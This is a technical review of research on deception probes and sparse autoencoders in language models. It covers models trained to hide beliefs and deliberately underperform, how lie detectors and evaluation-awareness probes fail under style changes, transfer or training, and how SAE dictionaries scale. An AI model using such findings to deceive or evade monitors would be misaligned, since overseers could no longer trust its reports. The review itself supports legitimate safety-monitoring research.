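In the widest comparison, *Did you lie?* from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They prompted each model to lie or be honest about trivia questions, using 64 prompts of each kind. They kept only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

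Two of the four detectors are activation probes. The Apollo probe, named after the group that developed the method, is trained on short factual statements paired with prompts to be honest or deceptive. It averages its score over the tokens of a response. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to whether it lied in its last message. The other two detectors don't use activations. One classifies the probabilities the model gives to each answer on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. In the other, a separate model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the transcript, including the model's written reasoning.

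All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. They were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the fraction of lies caught and the fraction of honest answers passed, and is 0.5 at chance. Its rank correlation with capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the detectors. The paper's results for each model give correlations of about 0.52 for the Apollo probe and 0.54 for Did-You-Lie.

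Capability here means a score on a benchmark index, not parameter count, and the two can differ widely. Llama-3.3-70B scores 14 on the index and Qwen 3.5 4B scores 27. Within single families, the results for the two probes depend less clearly on size:

| Model | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 4B | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 0.87 | 0.80 |
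| Qwen 3, 32B | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4, E2B | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4, E4B | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4, 26B | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 |

In Qwen 3, both probes improved up to 14B and got worse at 32B. In Gemma 4, the Apollo probe improved with every increase in size, while the Did-You-Lie probe's score fell from 0.82 to 0.68 across the three largest models. Whether lying appears easier or harder to read as Gemma 4 grows therefore depends on which probe is used.

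Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary responses. A probe that gives lies much higher scores than honest answers can still have low balanced accuracy if its threshold is too high or too low. They also chose the layer and type of classifier separately for each model, using other prompts and questions. One of the classifier types was a small neural network, so these results don't strictly measure linear decodability.

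### Models trained to hide a belief

When a model is prompted to lie, a probe might detect the instruction instead of the lie. To remove that cue, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny it when asked. Some believed the user was a woman, some believed the user was a man, and others deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. All were versions of Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B.

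The researchers checked that these models really held the beliefs, because a model that has only learned to say something false isn't lying. They kept only responses whose written reasoning mentioned the belief, and they tested two of the three groups of models on unfamiliar tasks, such as translating into a language where the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 models used the trained gender in 60% of such cases, and the Qwen 3.6 models did so in 78%.

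They then retrained the detectors for each of these models. The table gives medians for the trained models and for the original models when prompted to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

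The model that read the reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

The Apollo probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell much less than its balanced accuracy. Its AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, so much of the drop in balanced accuracy to 0.52 came from a threshold that no longer suited the data. The probes also lost accuracy for different reasons. On an untrained model given the gender secret in its prompt, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was already at chance, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie even without the training. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 on that model, which suggests that the training made the lie harder for that probe to detect.

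All 13 trained models have 27 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether larger models hide trained beliefs better. The improvement with capability applies only to prompted lies.

The activations may contain the information despite the low scores. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, and only one of them was lying. The transcripts had the same structure, but the researchers' strongest probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. This probe is a small transformer that combines many layers and tokens, so its success shows that the information is present but doesn't show that a linear probe at one layer could extract it. The researchers also report that their probes work better on larger models.

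### Accuracy against parameter count

*Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (Nordby, Pais and Parrack, 2026) tested probes on 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. AUROC for detecting outputs that the model "knows" are wrong rose by about 5% for every tenfold increase in parameters, with a correlation of 0.81. The range covers about two and a half tenfold increases, so the trend implies a rise of roughly 13% from the smallest model to the largest.

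The choice of layer could matter more than that. Nordby and colleagues found that the best layer varied between models and tasks, and that single-layer probes failed completely on some kinds of deception. Combining probes from several layers raised AUROC by 29% on a test about insider trading and by 78% on one where models deny having hazardous knowledge. The deception direction rotated gradually across layers. If a fixed relative depth suits a large model better than a small one, part of a trend with size could come from the choice of layer.

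In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found a steeper rise in probe accuracy over a smaller range of model sizes. They used Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, plus 1.5B and 7B versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Each model wrote arguments for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions, and a linear probe classified each argument from the activation at its last token. Accuracy was near chance in the 1.5B models, reached about 80% in the 7B and 14B models, and exceeded 90% in the DeepSeek 7B model. Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network.

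The text differed between models in this experiment. An evaluator classed only 66.5% of the 1.5B model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. Boxo and colleagues filtered out unsuitable arguments, but the small models' remaining arguments may still have been less clearly deceptive. The small models' low probe accuracy could therefore be due to less deceptive text, poor representations of deception, or both. Running the same text through every model would separate these causes.

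Width alone could also raise accuracy, since probes can read more from wider networks, even untrained ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a study of lie detectors for use in training, similarly found stronger detectors in larger Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models.

There is also evidence that detecting truth in larger models doesn't require more complicated probes. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on 13 base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3 families. With a million labelled examples, the neural networks' average AUROC was 0.001 to 0.004 lower than the linear probes'. If truth had moved into a non-linear form in some of these models, the neural networks should have outperformed the linear probes on them.

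### The dispute over evaluation awareness

Whether larger models represent "this is a test" more clearly is more controversial. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe at each layer was the difference between the mean activations for prompts about testing and prompts about real use, taken from 203 artificial contrasting pairs. They tested the probes on 400 other prompts from a situational awareness benchmark, averaging the score over each prompt's tokens.

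For each model, they plotted how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5. This distance grew with model size. But they left the Qwen models out of the main analysis, citing unusual patterns across layers and earlier reports that Qwen had seen benchmark data during training. Their appendix shows the Qwen models did not follow the trend. Outside Qwen, they name ten models in four families, and only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, so much of the curve comes from comparing different families.

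In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same probe construction and test prompts on 11 models, with more sizes in each family.

| Model | AUROC at the best layer | Relative depth of that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
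| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |

AUROC rose and fell with model size in Qwen 2.5 and declined in Gemma 2. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC of all 11 models, at 0.873, and Llama 3.2 3B had 0.694. With 200 test prompts of each kind, each value has a sampling error of roughly 0.025. The decline in Gemma 2 and the drop between the 3B and 7B Qwen models are much larger than that, but the difference between the 14B and 32B Qwen models could be due to chance.

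Manek also checked for signs that the models had memorised the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a question, they reproduced little of the rest, and every model predicted the questions less well than similar ones from the same benchmark. Neither result suggests that simple memorisation explains Qwen's pattern, though the models' training data could still have included a lot about AI testing in general.

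The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Qwen 2.5 is the only model family that both measured, and neither found a steady rise in probe accuracy for it. The dispute is over whether a general law can hold with Qwen 2.5 as an exception. Accuracy also declined in Gemma 2, so the evidence favours Manek's view that the trend depends on the family.

### How the best layer and the distance from 0.5 shape the curve

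Taking the best result over all layers favours deep models, because they have more layers to choose from. Suppose each layer's AUROC differs from 0.5 only through sampling error, independently of the other layers. With 400 test prompts, the largest distance from 0.5 would average about 0.066 over 26 layers and 0.077 over 80. In practice, neighbouring layers are similar, which weakens this effect. But the probe is built from one set of prompts and tested on another, so chance differences in wording can push AUROC much further from 0.5 than sampling error does. If these differences gave a typical distance of 0.1 at each layer, the largest distance would average about 0.23 over 26 layers and 0.27 over 80.

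Using the AUROC's distance from 0.5 adds to this because it counts a reversed probe as a good one. An AUROC of 0.3 means the probe usually scores real-use prompts as more test-like than tests, but it is as far from 0.5 as an AUROC of 0.7. If a model family's AUROC rose steadily from 0.35 to 0.5 to 0.65, its distance would fall from 0.15 to 0 and then return to 0.15. The distance also can't exceed 0.5, so a power law that keeps rising has to break down at some size.

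Layer-by-layer results in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) show how much these choices can matter. In Gemma 3 1B, AUROC is highest at the first layer (0.61) but farthest from 0.5 at layer 23 (0.38), so the choice of measure moves the "best layer" almost from one end of the network to the other. In Gemma 3 4B, the best layer's AUROC is a poor guide to the rest of the network. AUROC is 0.75 at layer 13, 0.44 at layer 14 and 0.72 at layer 15, and it is below 0.5 at 25 of the 33 layers.

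Manek's numbers may have the opposite problem. They seem from the paper's description to be the highest raw AUROC values, and a layer that separated the prompts well but in reverse would score below 0.5 and be passed over. Part of the decline in Gemma 2 could therefore come from a change of sign. The sign is also hard to interpret, because Manek builds the probe from a single answer token but averages over the whole prompt when testing it.

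Researchers can avoid the selection problem by choosing the layer on one part of the data and measuring accuracy on another. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) did this in a study of how models represent spelling. Picking the best layer on the test data had inflated accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, and not consistently more in deeper models. But the probes were trained and tested on the same kind of data, where accuracy tends to change smoothly across layers. The risk is greater for evaluation awareness, where probes have to transfer between datasets.

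The best layer may also shift for a simple reason, which is that the probe reacts to which words the prompts contain. In Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, the best relative depth of 0.021 corresponds to the first layer. Manek reads the activations before each layer's attention step, so by the paper's layer numbering the probe there uses only the embeddings of individual tokens, before the model has combined any words. Manek suggests instead that larger models represent the test context more abstractly and make it available earlier. Larger models might recognise tests in a more sophisticated way in later layers, but this result wouldn't be evidence of it.

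### Changes of style and type of lie

Near-perfect probe accuracy on one dataset can disappear when the text changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested linear probes on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. System prompts told the models to answer factual questions honestly or falsely, and the probes used the activation at the last token of the response. AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size.

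Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English and slang. The probes' average AUROC fell to 0.759 in the 4B model and to 0.485, slightly worse than chance, in the 27B model. Adding four of the styles to the probes' training data raised AUROC on the other four to 0.979 in the 4B model and 0.983 in the 27B model. The 27B model therefore still represented the information, but its original probe had relied on features that stopped working when the style changed. Kumar concludes that accuracy appeared to decline with size only because the probes' training data was too narrow.

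These probes apparently respond more to the instruction to lie than to a false answer. The models answered correctly in 29–41% of the cases where the prompt told them to lie, and excluding these cases made no difference to AUROC. If larger models represent instructions more distinctly, a probe could improve with scale without any change in how the model represents deception.

Probes also transfer badly between types of lie. Kumar tried using the layer that worked best for the new type of lie, but this didn't improve the results in either the 12B or the 27B model. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports an extreme case in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The first column shows results from an ordinary linear probe trained on other data. The last shows results from a probe trained on half of each test set, using activations from a follow-up question about deception. Both probes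 use a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

| Type of lie | Transferred probe, AUROC | Probe trained on that type, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human or an AI | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Every type was decodable, but the transferred probe ranked answers backwards for two of them. If scores were judged by their distance from 0.5, its result of 0.13 would count as better than 0.84, although a monitor with that result would mostly flag honest answers.

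One likely reason is that probes rely on surface features of their training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that the directions deception probes weight heavily appear to encode such features, while other directions encode the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly and transfer better. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, conclude that organisations should build separate probes for the kinds of deception they worry about. However, the median balanced accuracy of Cooney and colleagues' Apollo probe fell from 0.84 to 0.81 when it was trained on that paper's more varied data.

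These results make any trend with model size harder to interpret. If the training set contains a cue that larger models represent especially well, probe accuracy may rise with scale on the original test set but fall on dissimilar data in deployment.

### The number of deception directions

Boxo and colleagues also tried to count how many directions encode deception. They trained a linear probe, removed its direction from every activation, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy reached chance. This took about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. They suggest that larger models may have more deception-related directions.

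The count can also grow because a probe's weight vector usually isn't parallel to D, the difference between the class means. For the Qwen 2.5 7B probes in the first section, the typical cosine between the two was about 0.23. Removing a direction with that cosine leaves √(1 − 0.23²), or 97%, of D's length. Later probes can use the remaining difference, so a single difference between two class means can take many rounds to remove.

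If the scatter within the classes were equal in every direction, the ideal probe would be parallel to D, and one round would remove all the linear information about a difference in means. So the number of rounds depends on how uneven the scatter is, as well as on how many forms of deception the model represents. It also depends on the starting accuracy, which was already low in Qwen 3B. Removing D itself in each round and testing whether any probe still works would give a more meaningful count.

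Needing more rounds to remove a concept doesn't imply that the concept has a larger share of the variance, because the share depends on the length of D. Twenty weak directions and 100 weaker ones can add up to the same difference between the means.

### What probe accuracy implies about the share

Even an improvement in accuracy is compatible with a falling share. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, then

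AUROC = Φ(√(separability / 2))

For AUROC to rise from 0.85 to 0.90, separability must rise from about 2.1 to 3.3, a factor of 1.53. Suppose the model with the higher AUROC has ten times as many parameters, with width and depth scaled up in proportion. Parameter count is roughly proportional to depth times width squared, so the width grows by the cube root of ten, a factor of about 2.15. With an even background, separability is about 4 times the width times the share, so the share falls to 1.53/2.15, or about 0.71, of its value in the smaller model.

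Probe accuracy could therefore rise five points with each tenfold increase in model size, similar to the trend Nordby and colleagues found, while the concept's share of variance fell 29% at each step. The same gain could also accompany a rising share if the concept had moved into noisier directions. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases.

Kumar's results include something closer to a measurement of position in the spectrum. In addition to the full probes, Kumar trained probes on only the top few principal components, with these AUROC values:

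| Components | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

An ordinary linear probe reads a single direction, and it reached at least 0.998 on the same data. The first row therefore shows only that the top component is not that direction, although Kumar takes it as evidence against a single deception direction. The other rows give no sign that the contrast moves into the tail as Gemma 3 grows, since the largest model has the highest AUROC with five or ten components. However, the data are highly selective, as in Marks and Tegmark's plots of truth, because half the prompts contain an instruction to lie and little else separates the two halves. Kumar also computed some of the components from differences between contrasting activations, which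 would favour deception even more.

Several of these groups could compute the share from activations they have already extracted. Chaudhary and colleagues already calculate D at every layer, as does Manek, so both would only need to record its length before normalising it and calculate the total variance of the same activations. Kumar could do the same for four sizes of Gemma 3, with and without the changes of style. Boxo and colleagues have labelled activations for four sizes of Qwen 2.5, although each model's activations come from different text. Cooney and colleagues could also compare prompted with trained lies at a fixed size, to see whether training shrinks the difference between the means or only rotates it away from the probe's direction.

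*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* has the most suitable data for measuring truth's share of variance, with activations from seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and up to a million labelled examples. That is enough to estimate even a very small share precisely, and comparing the sizes would involve only one model family.

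## Sparse autoencoder studies

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of directions without labels. Its training objective penalizes unexplained variance, so a concept's share of the variance affects an SAE more directly than it affects a probe.

### How training ties the dictionary to variance

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized model. The procedure has four steps:

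1. Run text through the model, record the activation a for each token at the middle layer, and rescale all the activations by one constant.
2. For each dictionary entry, take the dot product of a with the entry's encoder vector, add a bias and replace a negative result with zero. This gives the entry's strength fᵢ on that token.
3. Multiply each entry's decoder vector wᵢ by its strength and add up the results, plus a fixed vector, to get the reconstruction â.
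4. Adjust all the vectors and biases to reduce the average loss over many tokens:

loss = |a − â|² + λ Σ fᵢ|wᵢ|

The second term penalises large strengths, so only a few entries are active on any token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

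The average of |a − â|² divided by the total variance tr(S) is the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. If a concept accounts for a share s of the variance and is uncorrelated with everything the dictionary already represents, adding an entry for it can lower that fraction by at most about s. An SAE that leaves 10% of the variance unexplained could therefore be missing a hundred concepts with shares of 0.1% each, and learning one of them would lower that figure only to 9.9%.

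Very large activation dimensions make the share of total variance explained even less informative. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. In that model, learning a concept that accounts for 0.1% of the variance outside the first component would raise the share of total variance explained by about 0.0001 percentage points. Across the models they tested, SAEs with 64 active entries left 12–33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

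### Why a small share is less of a problem than for PCA

PCA uses only the covariance matrix, which may not contain enough information to separate two features. Suppose two features are at right angles, each adds a vector of length 1 when present, and each appears independently in 1% of inputs. Every direction in their plane then has the same variance, so PCA could just as well return the two diagonals as the features themselves. The SAE's penalty favors the features' own directions. When one feature is present, a dictionary containing those directions needs one entry with a strength of 1, while a dictionary of diagonals needs two entries with strengths of 0.71, for a total of 1.41.

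PCA also cannot return more directions than the layer has dimensions, whereas an SAE can learn many times more. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs with 64 active entries reconstructed activations better than PCA with 64 components, even when the PCA was an adaptive variant.

Rarity doesn't make a feature unprofitable to represent, either. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length t with probability p. The penalty makes the SAE underestimate its strength by λ/2, so giving the feature its own entry lowers the average loss by

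p(t − λ/2)²

as long as t exceeds λ/2. This is positive however small p is. A rare feature goes without an entry only because the dictionary is finite and other features offer a larger gain. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that if all features are equally strong, the best dictionary with N entries represents the N most frequent ones.

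Whether a dictionary includes a feature depends on how the feature's variance ranks against that of other features, not on its share of the total. If a larger model adds a million features that each have less variance than the truth feature, the truth feature's share falls but its rank doesn't, so a dictionary of the same size should still include it. The limit of k active entries per token complicates this, because a larger model may also have more features present on each token.

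### Dictionary size and rare concepts

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept must be for a dictionary to include it. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. Each explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 entries active on an average token. The researchers then looked for entries dedicated to particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the training data.

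A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if the concept's frequency exceeded a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of working entries. An entry counts as working if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column gives the approximate threshold for each dictionary.

| Entries | Not working | Working entries | Frequency for even odds |
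|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working entries to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The model could list every London borough, but only about 60% of them had entries in the largest dictionary. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no entry of its own. For example, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

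A sparse autoencoder can have an entry for a concept that accounts for very little of the variance. If 300 equally strong entries are active on each token and together account for 65% of the variance, then by a rough calculation, an entry active on one token in 12 million accounts for about two ten-billionths of the total variance. PCA could not realistically be used to find a concept that small.

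Real dictionary entries differ in strength. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 32,000 entries on the vision model DINOv2 and found that rare entries tended to be strong when active and frequent ones weak. This pattern would make the entries' variances more equal than their frequencies, producing a heavier tail and stronger dilution. In the small networks of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, frequent features had longer vectors. Fel and colleagues studied only one model size, so their result doesn't show whether the pattern changes with scale.

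A concept's frequency also depends on the text used to train the SAE. Prompts that test a model's behaviour are rare on the web, so an SAE trained on web pages may have no feature for "this is a test", while one trained on a mixture with many such prompts could easily have several.

### Scaling laws for the error

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million entries on GPT-4 and fitted the unexplained fraction of variance as a function of the number of entries, n, and the number active, k. With k = 32, their formula becomes

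unexplained fraction ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 / n^0.163

This gives 36% for a dictionary of one million entries and 30% for one of 16 million. Doubling the dictionary reduces the second term by about 11%, but the first term remains however many entries are added.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also compares models of different sizes that share GPT-4's architecture and training set-up. With the number of active latents (k) fixed at 32, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This is the most direct evidence about scale from SAE studies.

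One way to interpret this is with the tail exponent from the theory section. If features are discrete and the variance of the i-th largest is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), the error left after learning the top n features falls as 1/n^α. An α of 0.163 would mean a tail exponent of about 1.16. At that exponent, going from 10,000 features to a million would cut each feature's share of variance by only about 12%. If the error fell more slowly in larger models, that would mean a heavier tail and stronger dilution.

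But this interpretation is loose, since it doesn't predict that the exponent in Gao and colleagues' fit changes with k. Larger models may also have more features present on each token. If so, 32 active entries would leave out more of them even if the tail had the same shape. Neither explanation shows which concepts lost variance, or whether any particular concept did.

### What the unexplained remainder contains

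Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the unexplained variance seems to be something other than missing concepts, which larger dictionaries would eventually capture. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, their fitted curve falls from 31% unexplained with 16,000 dictionary entries to 22% with a million, and levels off at 18.6%. If the fit holds beyond the sizes they measured, larger dictionaries would remove only about 3 of the remaining 22 percentage points.

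One study split each SAE's error vector into a part that linear regression could predict from the original activation and a part that it could not. A feature the SAE missed should appear mostly in the predictable part, because a linear map can read the feature from the activation and reproduce its vector. Across SAEs, the regression's average R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72.

As dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity, the predictable part of the SAEs' error shrank, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers. New SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on the unpredictable part, compared with 54% for the predictable part. This suggests that the unpredictable part contains fewer missing features, though the difference is small. Both parts harmed the model's predictions in proportion to their size.

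Larger SAEs mostly made large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. If the errors came only from rare concepts, larger dictionaries should eliminate the error on some tokens as they gain entries for those concepts.

Curved features could explain part of the constant remainder. Days of the week, for instance, can lie around a circle, which an SAE has to approximate with straight directions. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 844 SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and estimated how curved the set of activations is at each layer. In the 9B model, this measure alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how quickly the error fell with dictionary size.

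Curvature and dimension tend to rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary the two independently. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly the reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. The researchers fitted the two Gemma models separately and didn't test whether curvature increases with model size.

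Curved features could also leave an SAE with too few entries for rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues found that an SAE can keep reducing its loss on a circle by using more entries, each active on a shorter arc. Suppose the gain from the n-th entry on a curved feature shrinks as 1/n^(1+β), and the gain from the n-th most frequent ordinary feature shrinks as 1/n^(1+α). If β is smaller than α, nearly all new entries eventually go to the curved feature. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries represented only 3 million features, because most of the other entries went to a single common curved feature.

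Michaud and colleagues could not establish whether real SAEs behave this way. When they let the distance from the origin vary on their artificial surfaces, the gains levelled off early, which would prevent the problem. If the problem does occur, a huge dictionary could lack a concept even though the concept's frequency is well above one divided by the number of entries.

### One concept over several entries

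Ordinary features can also take up several dictionary entries. Templeton and colleagues found one entry for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If the eleven were equally strong, equally common and never active together, each would account for about an eleventh of the concept's variance. An entry's share can therefore fall steeply as the dictionary grows, even when the model stays the same.

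Splitting needn't reflect finer concepts in the model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data with two underlying features, each blurred by random noise in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries had a lower loss than the best two-entry dictionary, because the extra entries helped reconstruct the noise.

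The sparsity penalty can also make an entry inactive on some examples of its own concept, which researchers call absorption. Suppose one entry represents "starts with S" and another represents the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the SAE can lower the penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" entry's vector and switching the general entry off for that word. The reconstruction stays the same. Shi and colleagues report a case in Gemma 2 2B where an entry for words beginning with S was inactive on "short". The variance of such an entry understates the variance of the concept.

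### SAE features against probes

A dictionary that cleanly isolates a model's concepts should have entries that detect those concepts well. Gao and colleagues tested this on 61 yes-or-no tasks, choosing the single best entry for each. These entries did better than individual coordinates of the raw activation, and larger dictionaries generally did better than smaller ones.

The advantage disappears against stronger baselines. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), the raw coordinates came from a singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. The study picked one coordinate or one SAE entry per class using 600 labelled texts, then measured AUROC on 1,200 others. Across nine combinations of model and task, the SAE entries didn't improve on the raw coordinates. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, since each SAE had only 1,024 entries to choose from.

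Ordinary linear probes are an even stronger baseline. According to Shi and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on SAE entries did worse on average than ordinary probes in all four conditions tested: scarce data, unbalanced classes, noisy labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The SAE probes did better on some datasets. SAEs had also seemed to do better when researchers combined entries over many tokens, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that this advantage shrank once the ordinary probes could also combine tokens.

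When an SAE does poorly on a language-model task, we can't tell whether the SAE or the labels are at fault, because nobody knows the model's true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from known features. Linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. F1 combines the fraction of detections that are correct with the fraction of cases detected. The probes covered the 4,096 most frequent features, so extreme rarity doesn't explain the gap.

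Models trained on chess games give a similar result. The position of every piece is known, so dictionary entries can be checked against the actual board. Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionaries scored 0.48 when single entries were used to identify properties of the board, while linear probes scored 0.98. A concept can therefore be almost perfectly decodable even when no single entry identifies it well. An SAE can suggest concepts that nobody thought to label, but for a monitor that already has labelled data, it mostly adds a step that can lose information.

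### Comparing SAEs across model sizes

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) provide the best available material for comparing models of different sizes. They trained SAEs on Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. At four matching relative depths in each model, they offer dictionaries with roughly 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million entries, and target averages of 10, 50 and 150 active entries. They also repeated the training for one setting with different random seeds.

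None of these SAE studies measured how the frequency, strength or variance of a matched feature changes with model size. With the Gemma dictionaries, a researcher could run the same text through all five models and match features whose activations rise and fall on the same tokens, since the models' different widths prevent comparing the vectors directly. After excluding tokens with very large activations, the researcher would record how often each matched feature is active, how strong it is and what fraction of the total variance it contributes.

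A well-matched feature should be active about equally often in every model given the same text, so a change in its share of variance would have to come from its strength relative to everything else. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, and its contribution on those tokens has a squared length equal to 5% of the total variance. Its share is about 0.05%. If the squared length is only 2.5% in the next model, the share halves. Dilution would lower most features' shares by a similar proportion.

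Feature splitting could also lower a feature's measured share. A feature with one dictionary entry in the small model might have four in the large one, or the reverse, so the comparison should combine the contributions of all related entries and be repeated at every dictionary size. The features that lose the most variance may also have no entry in the larger model. Leaving them out would make shares look more stable than they are, so researchers would need to report how many features had no match.

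### Whether entries are the model's own units

A more basic objection is that a dictionary may reflect the training objective more than the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points also often learn different dictionaries. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, only 44–68% of entries had a close match in another run.

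Changing the training objective can change which dictionary entries recur across runs while barely affecting reconstruction. Among the 50 entries whose removal most harmed GPT-2's predictions, only 6.4% had a match in another run. Adding a small penalty on the entries' strengths raised this to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error outside the first component changed by less than 1%.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct directions. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known features and dictionaries of the same size. When some features were much more frequent than others, two common types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them belonging to the most frequent features. On Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries were scored on how accurately written descriptions predicted their entries' activity. Those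 with directions frozen at random values scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Defenders can reply that the dominant first component causes some of the instability. Delisle and Tan traced the disagreement over important entries to this component, which an SAE can rebuild from many different combinations of entries. When they removed it before training, 73–99.5% of the 50 most important entries recurred across runs in the affected models. However, the match rate for whole dictionaries hardly changed.

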